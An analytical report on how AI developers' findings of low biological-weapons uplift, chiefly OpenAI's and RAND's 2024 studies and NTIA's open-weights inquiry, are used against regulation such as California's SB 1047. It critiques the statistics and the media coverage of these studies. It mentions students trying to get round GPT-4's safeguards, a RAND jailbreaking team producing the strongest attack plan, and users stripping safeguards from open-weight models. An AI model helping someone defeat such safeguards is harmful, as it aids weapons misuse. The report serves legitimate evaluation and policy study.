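# AI developers' low-risk findings as arguments against binding regulation

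## What an uplift finding is and how it becomes an argument against a rule

In August 2024 Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the US House science committee, urged California's legislature to put aside SB 1047, an AI safety bill, for further study. In a letter to the legislator who introduced it, she wrote that there was "little scientific evidence" of mass-casualty harm from advanced AI models (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024).

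Developers of large AI models, and some outside researchers, test whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon, break into a computer network or cause other grave harm. A developer uses the results to decide whether and how to release the model. When the results show little added help, opponents of a binding rule can also cite them as a reason for lawmakers to hold back. But evidence that is good enough for deciding on the release of one model at one time may not be enough for deciding on a law that will cover many models over several years. Opponents also don't always rely on such evidence, and some of the best-known letters against SB 1047 cite no test of this kind.

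### The basic terms

*Uplift* is the improvement in a person's ability to do a harmful task that comes from having an AI model, compared with a stated baseline. The *baseline* is whatever the person has without the model, such as internet search or models already released. In a typical experiment, researchers assign people at random to two groups, give both groups the baseline and only one group the model, and set everyone the same task. Experts then score the work without knowing who had the model. In symbols:

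uplift = average score (baseline + model) − average score (baseline alone)

Organisations use the word "uplift" more loosely than the formula. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a proposed set of standards for such experiments, lists several conflicting meanings. The research organisation RAND counts any gain in human performance from AI access as uplift. The UK's AI Safety Institute ties uplift studies to harmful tasks that bad actors might attempt. OpenAI seldom uses the word, and has used it for the change in performance from one model version to the next, which involves no human participants. Two companies that report "low uplift" may therefore be describing very different results.

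For a baseline, some researchers try to limit the comparison group to the internet as it was in 2023, before AI text spread through it. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, warn that this is hard to do now that search engines have AI built in. A comparison participant who reads an AI summary at the top of a results page has received part of the treatment. This shrinks the measured difference between the groups, even though the model is as helpful as before.

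*Marginal risk* is the risk a model or release adds beyond what existing technology or existing models already create. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) sets out six steps for assessing it: identify the threat, describe the existing risk, describe the existing defences, gather evidence of added risk, ask how easily defenders could adapt, and state the uncertainties and assumptions. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US Commerce Department agency, adopted a stricter definition for models whose weights are widely available. It counted a risk as marginal only if the risk was greater than that from closed models, greater than that from other technologies and smaller models, and greater for future releases than for those already public.

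Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) point out in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that a series of small marginal risks can add up to a large one. Suppose each of ten releases raises the risk by 3 percent over its level after the previous release. No single increase looks alarming, but after the tenth release the risk is about 34 percent higher than at the start.

*CBRN* stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A *capability threshold* is a level of dangerous ability, set in a developer's own safety framework, above which the developer promises stronger safeguards. An *open-weight model* is one whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and modify. Nobody can recall such a model once it is released. *Regulatory forbearance* is a decision by lawmakers or officials not to impose or enforce a binding rule.

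### Three kinds of assurance

A *developer assurance* is a developer's published conclusion that its model poses limited risk of misuse or catastrophe. It may rest on a study with human participants, a determination under the developer's own framework, or a comparison with other models.

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) offers an assurance based on a human study. The company gave biology experts and students either the internet alone or the internet and GPT-4, and concluded that GPT-4 gave "at most a mild uplift" in accuracy. The differences were not statistically significant. Researchers call this a *null result*, which does not show that there is no difference.

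In a threshold ruling, a developer instead judges whether a model has reached a capability level set by the company. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) lists the levels at which the company thinks a model could contribute to severe harm. If a model reaches none of them, Google deems its risk acceptable for further development and deployment. OpenAI issued a ruling of this kind in August 2025 for gpt-oss, its first open-weight models since 2019. According to Bengio and colleagues, OpenAI reported that even adversarially fine-tuned versions did not reach its high capability thresholds. Such a ruling depends on where the company sets the threshold, and a model can give real help without reaching it. The ruling also depends on judgement, and Google acknowledges that its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis".

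Assurances about open weights usually rest on comparisons with models that are already public. In *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, the AI company Thinking Machines concluded that releasing its Inkling models was unlikely to add material risk beyond what existing open-weight models posed. That conclusion doesn't establish how dangerous Inkling is in absolute terms, because if existing models are dangerous, a new one can be equally dangerous and still add little risk by comparison. The company called a finding that a model does not advance the dangerous frontier "important but not sufficient", and it also considered whether Inkling made harmful abilities easier to use. NTIA similarly warned in 2024 that assessing marginal risk did not make it wise to distribute an unsafe open model merely because equally unsafe systems existed.

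A single document can use more than one of these bases. Even when a Google model crosses a misuse threshold, the company's framework lets it count the availability of similar, poorly guarded models elsewhere as a sign that its own release adds little risk.

### From the finding to the argument

Spelled out in full, the case for forbearance has five parts:

1. The model tested adds little to what a would-be attacker can already do.
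2. The test captured what matters for real harm.
3. The result holds for the models the rule will cover.
4. The rule's benefit is therefore small.
5. So the rule should wait.

A letter to a governor has room for the opening claim and the conclusion. The claims between them need evidence of their own.

A study can support the claim that a model adds little help only if it was large enough to detect a difference that would matter. OpenAI acknowledged that its sample of 100 people allowed it to detect only very large effects. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson and colleagues, 2025) reports that a pilot with ChatGPT o1 also lacked the statistical power to yield significant results. If even the upper end of a study's confidence interval, the range of effects compatible with the data, would be harmless, "adds little" is a fair summary. Otherwise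 the question remains open.

Someone must also decide, preferably in advance, how large a gain is harmless. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, did so for a study at Amazon with 527 usable sets of attack plans. They counted uplift as material only if the gain was statistically significant and at least a tenth of the scoring range. The gain also had to appear both when participants wrote plans with the model from the start and when they used it to revise plans first written without it. Fixing such criteria in advance protects against convenient readings afterwards, but it also reduces a graded result to a yes or a no. In the chemical domain, for example, the model gave some help with the operational side of revised plans, but the verdict was still no material uplift.

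*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends a significance level of 0.005 for new causal claims, ten times stricter than the customary 0.05. This is prudent when the main concern is a false discovery, but when "no effect" is the reassuring answer, a stricter test makes that answer easier to obtain. The accompanying advice to report effect sizes and intervals is therefore especially important. Walsh (2024) reported a related objection from critics of OpenAI's study, that a correction in the analysis had changed what counted as significant.

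An uplift study should use tasks that resemble the difficult stages of a real attempt, with the tools, time and collaborators an attacker could have. OpenAI's participants wrote answers and did not try to make anything. They worked alone, in sessions of up to five hours, with a GPT-4 that had no browsing or data-analysis tools. Such a test can overstate or understate the help a model would give in a real attempt. Kapoor and colleagues noted that access to information might not be a major barrier to a biological attack, in which case even a large gain in written scores would change little. But a model might leave those scores unchanged and still help a novice fix a failing experiment. Tests of an open-weight model must also include versions without safeguards, because users can remove the safeguards. Thinking Machines tested such versions of Inkling.

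The Amazon study shows why the state of the model matters. The model tested gave material uplift in the radiological domain. Amazon then changed the training data and updated its content moderation system, and follow-up tests put the model below the threshold. That result is relevant to a model that runs on the company's own servers, but it would be a poor guide to a downloadable copy, which anyone could run without the moderation system.

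A statute will apply to models that do not exist when legislators vote on it. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* advises readers to treat a single study as informative about "a specific configuration", not AI in general. NTIA was similarly cautious about its own evidence in 2024, saying that research on released models gave "relatively little support" for conclusions about future releases. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* describes an OpenAI model of June 2026 as highly capable on every biology and biosecurity benchmark the testers ran, with OpenAI's biological risk filters switched off. Benchmarks measure a model's answers, not how much it helps a person, so this is not an uplift finding, but it is reason enough not to apply a GPT-4 result to such a model without a new trial. Anyone applying a finding to later models needs results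 from successive models or a forecast with a stated margin of error.

**A small benefit from the rule.** Even a sound finding of low uplift is only one part of an estimate of harm. In rough form:

added expected harm = number of attempts × increase in the chance of success × harm per success

An uplift study bears only indirectly on the middle term, because it measures scores on a task. A small increase multiplied by a very large harm can still be a large number. The other terms are mostly guesswork. In its safety report on Gemini 3 Pro, Google DeepMind called its estimates of harm "highly uncertain" because it lacked historical and empirical data. The rule may also address dangers that the study did not examine. For example, a biology trial has no bearing on the benefit of a duty to test for cyberattack skills. Opponents need only show that the benefit is smaller than the cost, and Lofgren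 devoted much of her letter to the bill's likely cost to California's economy and to open-source development.

Whether lawmakers should wait for more evidence depends on how much harm a delay would do and whether they could make up for it later. Bengio and colleagues call this the "evidence dilemma", in which early action can entrench ineffective rules and waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed. The dilemma is harder with open weights, because nobody can withdraw them once the evidence arrives. After the governor vetoed SB 1047, Lofgren said that any AI risk framework should rest on "empirical data" (House Science Committee Democrats, *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto*, 2024). No uplift study can settle whether missing data should count against the rule or against the developer, because that is a dispute about the burden of proof.

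### Rules on release and rules on testing

How much a finding of low uplift counts against a rule depends heavily on what the rule does. Some rules forbid or delay the release of a model's weights, or require a licence for it. Others require developers to test their models, publish safety plans or report incidents, but leave the release decision to them.

A finding of low marginal risk is a strong argument against restricting a model's release, because withholding one model achieves little if equally capable ones can already be downloaded. NTIA recognised the limit of this reasoning when it wrote that the comparison with weights already public was most relevant to policies that restrict availability. A testing duty provides information, which is most useful when nobody knows whether the next model will resemble the last. This year's reassuring result itself came from a test. It could count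 against a duty to keep testing if several generations of models had produced equally low results with narrow margins of error, so that another round was unlikely to reveal enough to justify doing it.

A bill can itself include an uplift test, as an early text of SB 1047 did. As the California Senate Judiciary Committee summarised it, the text defined a "hazardous capability" in terms of harms, such as mass-casualty weapons, that would be "significantly more difficult to cause without access to a covered model". A developer could make a "positive safety determination" if it could reasonably exclude such a capability, with a margin for safety and for later modification of the model. A sound finding of low uplift would therefore have helped a developer comply with the bill, so it is an odd reason to oppose having such a law.

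The two camps also disagreed about what kind of rule the bill was. Lofgren predicted that developers facing liability for other people's misuse would stop releasing open models, so a safety duty would in effect restrict releases. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024), who supported the bill, stressed in *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* that the bill had no licensing regime and did not require companies to get a government agency's permission. If Lofgren was right about the bill's practical effect, a finding of low marginal risk was more relevant to the debate.

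### Direct, indirect and parallel use

A low-risk finding and a campaign against a rule can coexist without being connected. This report uses three terms to describe how closely they are linked.

*Direct use* is when an opponent of the rule cites the finding itself. NetChoice's *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024), which the technology trade group signed with seven other organisations, called the bill's harms "theoretical" and quoted academic research as finding that language models "pose no existential threat to humanity". This is direct use of an outside finding, but the research was not an uplift study, because it concerned whether models can learn new skills independently rather than what a person could do with a model's help.

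*Indirect use* means that the opponent cites a document that relies on the finding. Lofgren supported her sentence about scientific evidence by citing the paper by Kapoor and colleagues, who had cited the OpenAI study and a similar one from RAND in a footnote. This connects her letter to the OpenAI study only weakly, because the paper's main conclusion came from a wider survey of misuse research. The claim also changed between documents. OpenAI had reported a mild gain too uncertain to be conclusive. Kapoor and colleagues judged existing research "insufficient" to characterise the marginal risk of open models. Lofgren wrote that there was little evidence of harm and gave this as a reason to doubt the bill.

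*Parallel use* means that someone opposes the rule after the finding is published but does not cite it. The joint veto letter makes parallel use of OpenAI's study, which it does not mention even though the study had been public for about seven months. A single letter can make direct use of one finding and parallel use of another. A quotation or footnote establishes direct use, and a traceable chain of citations establishes indirect use, although neither proves that the finding swayed the official who read it. The only evidence for parallel use is the dates, which fit equally well whether the finding shaped the general mood or the letter's signatories had never read it.

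## The OpenAI and RAND studies of January 2024

The two studies in Kapoor and colleagues' footnote were published on 25 January 2024 (RAND) and 31 January 2024 (OpenAI). Both had people produce written work about a biological attack, some with a language model and some without, and neither found a statistically significant difference. OpenAI's participants did slightly better with a model, while RAND's did slightly worse.

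### OpenAI's GPT-4 study

OpenAI wanted a "tripwire", a test that would give warning if a model made information about biological threats easier to get than the internet already does. It recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. It randomly assigned half of each cohort to use only the internet and their own knowledge, and gave the other half GPT-4 as well, making four groups of 25. The students were more educated and experienced than OpenAI had expected, with a median age of 25.

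Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy, wrote one task for each of five stages of creating a threat: ideation, acquisition, magnification (producing enough of the agent), formulation and release. Each task concerned a different agent and process, so that nobody could combine the answers into one usable plan. Every participant attempted all five in random order. The five-hour limit mattered little, since the median participant needed about three hours and only two of the 100 failed to finish.

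An expert from Gryphon, who did not know which participants had used GPT-4, graded the answers on ten-point scales for accuracy (whether they included the key steps) and completeness (whether they included the details needed to carry out those steps). A second expert confirmed the grades, and OpenAI checked them again with an automated grader. The graders also scored innovation, while OpenAI recorded the time taken and asked participants how hard they had found each task. Walsh pointed out that on the accuracy scale, a participant who missed an early step got no credit for later ones and could score about the same as someone who had found nothing. Such scoring can spread results widely, which makes a difference between group averages harder to detect.

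Experts with GPT-4 scored on average 0.88 points higher for accuracy and 0.82 points higher for completeness than experts without it. For students, the gains were 0.25 and 0.41 points. None of these differences was statistically significant. OpenAI found no clear effect on innovation, time or perceived difficulty, and it suspected that part of the gain in completeness came from language models' tendency to write at length. It also counted how many people scored at least 8 out of 10 for accuracy, a level it treated as grounds for concern. On almost every task, more people reached that level with GPT-4 than without it, but these differences were not statistically significant either.

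The experts used a research-only version of the model that answered dangerous questions directly, while the students used the standard version and spent some of their time trying to get round its safeguards. By one rough count, about 10 percent of student conversations contained a refusal or technical error, against about 1 percent for experts. The students' smaller gain may therefore reflect the safeguards as well as their lack of expertise. The experts' gain of 0.88 is more relevant to a debate about open-weight models.

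Participants with access to GPT-4 did not have to use it, and some never did. This probably shrank the measured difference, although OpenAI argued that real attackers might also overlook a useful tool. The company wrote that access to the research version "may increase experts' ability to access information about biological threats". It called for more work and said that future systems might give malicious actors sizable benefits.

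### The dispute over the statistics

Twenty tests of a useless treatment at the 5 percent level will produce one "significant" result on average. The Bonferroni correction guards against this by dividing the 5 percent among all the tests. OpenAI wrote in an appendix that it ran a one-sided test, which looks only for improvement, for each metric, task and cohort, and then applied this correction. Five metrics, five tasks and two cohorts make 50 comparisons. If OpenAI divided by 50, a result needed a p-value below 0.001 to count as significant.

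The company added in a footnote that the difference "would be statistically significant" if it had assessed only total accuracy and had not adjusted for multiple comparisons. The footnote follows a sentence about both cohorts, so it is unclear whether it refers to the experts, the students or both groups combined.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and professor emeritus at New York University, criticized the Bonferroni correction in February 2024. He argued that it suits a search through many unrelated outcomes without a hypothesis, whereas OpenAI's study needed only one test of an obvious hypothesis, that a language model makes people more accurate. He said the company had done the opposite of p-hacking, which means running test after test until something looks significant, and had made a real result disappear, probably by accident.

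OpenAI largely agreed with Marcus about which error was worse. It wrote that standard methods try to avoid false positives, but that a false negative could do far more harm when the test serves as a tripwire. But accuracy was one of five outcomes measured in two cohorts, and singling it out after seeing the data would bring back the risk of false positives that the correction is meant to reduce. An uncorrected test is fully convincing only if the researchers chose it beforehand. Marcus himself asked for a follow-up with more experts and a single preregistered test, meaning one that the researchers commit to publicly before they collect data.

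Some of Marcus's other arguments are weaker. He noted that on each of the five tasks, experts with GPT-4 reached the 8-out-of-10 level more often than those without it, and he compared this to five coin tosses all landing heads, a 1 in 32 chance. But the same 50 experts did all five tasks, so the results were not independent. If the random draw happened to put stronger biologists in the GPT-4 group, that group would have an advantage on every task. Marcus also cited the formulation task, where 4 of 25 experts with GPT-4 reached that level, against 1 of 25 without it. This fourfold difference comes from only five people. If GPT-4 made no difference, at least four of those five would still land in the GPT-4 group about 17 percent of the time.

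His objection to treating the result as reassuring is much harder to answer, because a null result from 25 people per group would be weak evidence of safety even if OpenAI had used the right statistical correction.

### RAND's red-team exercise

Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024), in *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, reported a red-team exercise, in which researchers play the part of the attacker. They formed 12 teams of three and gave each team one of four fictional scenarios, which included a doomsday cult and a private military company. In each scenario, one team had only the internet, and the other two also had a language model, identified only as LLM A for one team and LLM B for the other. The teams had seven weeks and up to 80 hours per member to write a full operational plan.

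Four experts in biology and four in security rated the plans on a nine-point scale of feasibility. They gave provisional ratings, argued over them at a two-day meeting and then submitted final ones. Mouton and colleagues combined the biological and operational ratings into a viability score:

viability = √(biological feasibility × operational feasibility)

This formula penalises lopsided plans because an attack needs both parts to work. A plan rated 3 for both scores 3.0, while one rated 5 and 1 scores 2.2.

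Plans written without a model averaged 3.52, and plans written with one averaged 3.30. The difference of −0.22 was far from significant (p = 0.64). Teams with LLM A scored 0.12 higher than the internet-only teams, and teams with LLM B scored 0.56 lower. Teams with a model scored 0.75 points lower on biology and 0.31 higher on operations, but neither difference was significant. No plan came close to being workable, and all of them fell in the bands that the researchers labelled "untenable" and "problematic".

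The teams' complaints help to explain the scores. LLM A refused many detailed questions, and its users went back to search engines. LLM B was more forthcoming, but its users had to check its answers, and it gave useful material in small pieces. The researchers therefore added a team skilled at jailbreaking, or getting around a model's safeguards. Its score of 5.24 was the highest. Mouton and colleagues attributed this success to careful reading of the academic literature. Only four judges rated the team's plan, and they did so without the discussion that had lowered other plans' ratings by more than half a point on average. Two further teams, which had operational experience but little knowledge of biology or language models, scored 2.12 and 1.25 despite having a model. Team composition seemed to matter more than access to a model.

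The researchers gave several possible reasons for the null result. Their colleagues may have been unable to imitate real attackers, or the rules of the exercise may have prevented a good plan. In either case, the study would have found nothing even if the models were dangerous. Another possible reason is that biological attacks are very hard to plan. In support, the researchers cited a database in which only 36 of 209,706 terrorist attacks over 50 years were biological.

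The RAND researchers wrote that their results "do not and could not disprove the existence of risk". They had not tested models without guardrails, and they did not know whether attack planning lay "just beyond" what the models could do or far outside it. Yet they concluded, without qualification, that such planning was beyond the capability of the models available in summer 2023. The comparison of 12 scores could not establish that conclusion alone, but the chat logs gave it some support, since the researchers found no output in them that gave a team a meaningful advantage over the internet.

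### Two different tests

| | OpenAI | Mouton and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Who took part | 100 individuals, 25 per group | 12 teams of three in the main comparison |
| Time | One session of up to 5 hours | Up to 80 hours per person over seven weeks |
| Task | Five separate questions with set answers | One complete attack plan |
| Model | GPT-4, without refusals for the experts | Two unnamed models, with safeguards |
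| Main score | Accuracy out of 10 | Viability out of 9 |
| Difference with a model | +0.88 (experts), +0.25 (students) | −0.22 |

OpenAI suggested that these differences in design, above all its research-only model and larger sample, might explain why its results leaned towards uplift and RAND's did not. The refusals are especially important for policy because an exercise in which the model keeps refusing to answer partly tests its safeguards. RAND's result is therefore some evidence of how much help a company-hosted chatbot would have given an attacker in 2023, but much weaker evidence about a downloadable model whose safeguards the attacker has removed.

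RAND's exercise was closer to a real conspiracy in other ways. Its teams had time to read, divide the work and revise, and they had to combine the biology and the operation in one plan. But a team with 240 hours can find much of what a model would have supplied in an afternoon, so a model that mainly saves time may make no visible difference to the final plan. OpenAI gave many more people short questions with objective answers, which made the comparison cleaner but tested a narrower ability.

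### What a null result can exclude

The *statistical power* of a study is its chance of detecting an effect of a given size if the effect is real. Researchers usually aim for 80 percent. For two equal groups and a two-sided test at the 5 percent level, the smallest effect that a study can detect with that power is roughly:

smallest detectable difference ≈ 2.8 × standard deviation × √(2 ÷ people per group)

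The standard deviation measures how widely individual scores spread around their average. With 25 people per group, the formula gives a smallest reliably detectable gain of about 0.8 standard deviations. Suppose, for illustration, that accuracy scores in OpenAI's study had a standard deviation of 2 points. The study could then reliably detect only gains of about 1.6 points or more. If GPT-4 truly raised experts' scores by 0.88 points, a study of this size would miss the effect about two times in three. With a significance threshold of 0.001, as a Bonferroni correction for 50 tests would require, the study would miss the effect about 19 times in 20.

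A confidence interval makes the same limitation easier to see. On the same assumption, the 95 percent interval for the experts' gain is:

0.88 ± 1.96 × 2 × √(2 ÷ 25) = 0.88 ± 1.11

The interval runs from about −0.2 to 2.0. It includes zero, so the result is not significant, but it also includes a gain of 2 points on a ten-point scale, which could raise a score from 6 to the 8 that OpenAI regarded as concerning. The same calculation for students gives an interval from about −0.9 to 1.4.

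The true standard deviation was probably somewhat smaller. If OpenAI's footnote refers to the experts' gain of 0.88, that gain could have been significant in a one-sided test only if the standard deviation was below about 1.9. At 1.5, the confidence interval would run from just above zero to 1.7. A smaller standard deviation would strengthen the evidence that GPT-4 helped, without ruling out a large effect.

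OpenAI would have needed an *equivalence test* to conclude that GPT-4 gave no meaningful help. In such a test, researchers first set a margin, the largest gain they regard as harmless, and then check whether the data rule out a larger one. An ordinary test assumes no effect unless there is strong evidence of one, so noise in a small study makes a reassuring result more likely. The same study would fail an equivalence test, which assumes that the effect could be large until the data show otherwise. A full equivalence test also checks that the model does not make people perform much worse, but only the upper limit matters for safety.

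With the same assumed standard deviation of 2, the upper limit for the experts in a one-sided test at the 5 percent level is about 1.8 points, so the study could not rule out a gain of 1 point. Even if GPT-4 gave no help, OpenAI would have needed about 50 people per group for an 80 percent chance of showing that the gain was below 1 point, and about 200 per group for a margin of half a point. Nobody had firm grounds for choosing that margin in 2024, and OpenAI said it did not know what increase in access to information would be dangerous. It had kept the sample small to limit how many people the study exposed to hazardous material.

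RAND's figures allow a similar calculation without an assumed spread. The difference of −0.22 and its reported t-value of −0.49 imply a standard error of about 0.45, which, with so few teams, gives a 95 percent interval from roughly −1.2 to 0.8 points. Taken at face value, the exercise excludes a gain of more than about 0.8 points in the average viability of plans. A gain of that size would have left the typical plan in the "problematic" band. For LLM A alone, with four teams on each side, the upper limit is about 1.8 points. Mouton and colleagues said that their sample could have detected a change of approximately 1.0. By this arithmetic, 1.0 is about the smallest observed difference that would have reached significance, and the exercise would have missed a true effect of that size about half the time.

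Not all researchers think uplift studies should aim for this kind of precision. After its pilot, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* advised against seeking statistical power or formal hypothesis tests, on the grounds that people differ too much and the outcomes are too hard to measure. It recommended describing in detail how a model helps and where it fails. Such descriptions may well help a developer decide which safeguards to build, but anyone who tells a legislature that a model adds little still needs an upper bound on the uplift. Even an underpowered study can supply one, as *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) did for a later laboratory trial.

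### From "mild uplift" to "no effect"

Some journalists reported both the "mild uplift" in OpenAI's summary and the warning that it was inconclusive. The Decoder's *OpenAI explores how good GPT-4 is at creating bioweapons* repeated the company's wording, reported the scores and described the results as preliminary at best, because GPT-4 had no access to tools. Anders (2024) preserved the direction of the finding in *GPT-4 only makes it slightly easier to create a bioweapon, OpenAI says*, but her headline presented a tentative gain as established.

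Other outlets reported a difference in test scores as a level of danger. Bloomberg's headline was *OpenAI says GPT-4 poses little risk of helping create bioweapons*, though OpenAI had not measured the chance of an attack or the harm one would do. Quartz went further and opened its article by saying that GPT-4 "doesn't pose a risk" of helping people create biological threats. That opening contradicted OpenAI's own interpretation, quoted later in the article, that GPT-4 might help experts and that more work was urgent.

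Within days, people were reporting both that OpenAI's experiment had found no effect and that it had found a significant one. A post on the forum LessWrong, titled *OpenAI report also finds no effect of current LLMs on viability of bioterrorism attacks*, gave the scores and explained that the study could not detect small effects, then said it showed that models had no strong effect. With 25 people per group, the study could not establish even that. The poster later added a note about Marcus's objection. The blog post *OpenAI says there’s only a small chance ChatGPT will help create bioweapons* passed on the result in OpenAI's footnote, quoting a news report that GPT-4 had given all participants a "statistically significant" advantage in total accuracy.

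*GPT-4 Biothreat Risk is Low*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, came nearest to a policy argument. It called the added risk "negligible" and presented the study as a welcome antidote to "AI alarmists", whose fears could slow down beneficial technology. It accurately reported that the experts had gained 0.88 points and that the difference was not significant, but concluded from this that GPT-4 was no more useful than a web search. It ended by saying that measurements of risk could guide regulators, and did not oppose any particular rule.

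Gizmodo suspected that OpenAI had published the study to calm policymakers after President Biden's October 2023 executive order cited the danger of AI-assisted biological weapons. Gizmodo offered no evidence of this motive, and OpenAI's repeated calls for further research make it less plausible.

RAND itself made the strongest restatements of its finding. In the report's abstract, RAND said that existing models "did not measurably change the risk" of an attack, which still refers to measurement. According to DailyAI, the press release was titled *Current Artificial Intelligence Does Not Meaningfully Increase Risk of a Biological Weapons Attack*. In a newsletter item, *Does AI Increase the Operational Risk of Biological Attacks?* (2024), RAND wrote that the results suggested today's models "do not increase the operational risk" of an attack by a nonstate actor, though it added that research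 should continue as the technology evolved. By then, a finding of no significant difference between 12 plans had become a claim about the risk of attacks in general, with no mention of the small sample or the models' refusals.

Walsh objected in March 2024 that both organisations may have overstated their results, because RAND had studied only planning and OpenAI only access to information. DailyAI took RAND's result to mean that ChatGPT would tell people nothing they could not already find on Google, although RAND had not named the models it tested. DailyAI also treated the study as a victory for Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, who had criticised the same team's preliminary report in 2023 for making biological weapons sound too easy to build.

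### Findings about the models of 2023

OpenAI tested a mid-2023 version of GPT-4, and RAND tested models available that summer. Developers have long since released more capable models. The tested models were already about a year old when NTIA drew on the RAND study in its 2024 inquiry into open weights, and when Lofgren wrote to California that August. By June 2025, OpenAI expected its upcoming models to reach the high-risk level of its own framework (Fortune, 2025).

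RAND later published a very different assessment of newer models. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argued that flawed safety assessments may create a false sense of security. They particularly criticised those that rely on tacit knowledge as a barrier, meaning the practical skill that people supposedly cannot learn from written instructions. Their conclusion about 2025 models does not show that the 2024 study was wrong about 2023 models. But Mouton and colleagues had left open how far attack planning lay beyond the models they tested, so lawmakers could not judge from their study how many later generations of models its result would cover.

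## The US government's inquiry into open model weights, 2024

A month after RAND published its study, the US Commerce Department asked the public whether the government should restrict the release of open-weight models. President Biden had ordered the inquiry in October 2023, in his executive order on AI. The order told the Secretary of Commerce, acting through the head of NTIA, to consult companies, academics and civil society, then report to the president on the benefits and risks of such models and recommend a policy.

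NTIA published its request for comment in February 2024, received 332 replies and held two public events. It drew heavily on this feedback for its July 2024 report, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*.

The order limited the inquiry to "dual-use foundation models", which it defined as broadly trained models with at least tens of billions of parameters that perform well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that seriously threaten security or public health. One example was a model that substantially lowers the barrier for non-experts to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. NTIA acknowledged that size was a poor guide to ability. Meta's Llama 3 8B was too small to meet the definition, yet it beat Llama 2 70B, which met it, on a number of benchmarks.

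NTIA considered three policies: restricting open weights, monitoring them, and accepting or promoting openness. It chose monitoring. NTIA concluded that the evidence did not show either that restrictions were warranted or that they would never be appropriate, so it advised against restricting open weights "at this time". It also urged the government to encourage audits and disclosures and, where appropriate, to require them.

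### The marginal-risk framework

NTIA built its analysis on marginal risk, and it found that commenters generally agreed with this approach. Many of them drew on the framework that Kapoor and colleagues had published in the same week as the request for comment. The framework adapts threat modelling from computer security, and it has six steps:

1. **Identify the threat.** The analyst names the misuse, how someone would carry it out, and who that person is. A lone hacker has different methods and resources from a state agency.
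2. **Describe the existing risk.** People already run scams and spread disinformation without open models, and that level of harm is the starting point.
3. **Describe the existing defences.** These include technical measures such as spam filters and legal ones such as criminal penalties.
4. **Gather evidence of marginal risk.** A model that repeats what is on Wikipedia duplicates an existing risk, while one that overwhelms the police with new material adds to it. If the comparison is with a closed model, the analyst must check how well that model's safeguards work.
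5. **Ask how easily defenders could adapt.** They may be able to build new defences, sometimes with the same models.
6. **State the uncertainties and assumptions.** One example is how fast models will improve and how cheap they will be to run.

Kapoor and colleagues applied the framework in full to two examples and reached different conclusions. They judged the marginal risk low for automated searches for software flaws, which attackers and defenders had both carried out for years with older tools. For sexual images of real people made without their consent, they found a considerable marginal risk and no easy defence. Open models had already caused documented harm of that kind.

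For biological weapons, they instead scored how fully a published study covered the six steps, as they did with one study for each of seven kinds of misuse. The biology study was a 2023 paper by Gopal and colleagues, who had asked whether releasing the weights of future language models would give many people access to pandemic agents. The paper got full credit only for identifying the threat that untrained individuals could obtain and create a dangerous pathogen. It got partial credit for existing defences, because it discussed the scarcity of skilled researchers but not controls on buying materials. It got no credit for the other four steps. In particular, Gopal and colleagues had not compared the model with information already on the internet, or examined how easily users could get round a closed model's safeguards.

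Six of the seven studies were incomplete by this measure. Kapoor and colleagues added that an incomplete study was not necessarily flawed, but was not enough on its own to show that open models increased the risk. Their result was therefore about the quality of the warnings and did not establish how large the danger was.

They did not score the reassuring studies. The OpenAI and RAND trials appear only in a footnote, which says they found that access to language models "does not significantly increase access to information" needed for an attack. That is accurate if "significantly" is meant in the statistical sense, but neither trial could support the claim in the everyday sense of the word.

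The paper's policy advice put the burden of proof on those who wanted new rules. Governments could consider further intervention once research had reduced the uncertainty, if the marginal risk then proved large enough to warrant concern. Kapoor and colleagues also wrote that their framework does not weigh a model's benefits against its risks, so it cannot settle whether to release one, and that it does not cover risks nobody has yet thought of.

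### Meta's comment

Meta, which releases the weights of its Llama models, sent NTIA a comment of nearly 50 pages in March 2024. Meta asked the government to minimise restrictions on open-source AI and to judge open models by a "marginal risk analysis", citing a paper by Kapoor and colleagues. One of the paper's 25 authors, Joelle Pineau, was Meta's vice president of AI research. The two lead authors worked at Princeton and Stanford.

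Meta compared open models with existing technology and with closed models. For the first comparison, it used the example of phishing, in which criminals send deceptive emails to steal passwords or money. A language model can write such emails, but Meta argued that the harm arises only when someone acts on one, and that criminals don't need a model to write them. For the second, it argued that secrecy offers limited protection because outsiders can steal a closed model's weights, insiders can leak them, and users can defeat the safeguards.

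Neither comparison is much use for judging the risk from biological weapons. Phishing is a convenient example for Meta's case because it is already common and easy. Very few people can make a biological weapon, so help that made a novice competent could matter far more than help with phishing. The risk of leaks is a good reason not to treat closed models as safe, but publishing the weights makes it certain that they will be available.

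Meta wrote that it had run "specific tests" of whether Llama 2 could help someone produce nuclear, biological, chemical or cyber weapons. It gave no results and referred readers to the model's research paper. It had also engaged outside experts to help test future large models, especially for chemical and biological risks. NTIA had asked how hostile states or groups might use open weights to threaten public health, among other things. Meta replied that such actors would use any technology they could, open or closed, and did not assess the biological risk.

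Meta's main objection to binding rules was that researchers lacked consensus on how to evaluate some of the risks, so requiring particular measurements was premature. It recommended building agreement on standards "rather than look to implement hard law at this time", although it supported federal legislation to develop common standards.

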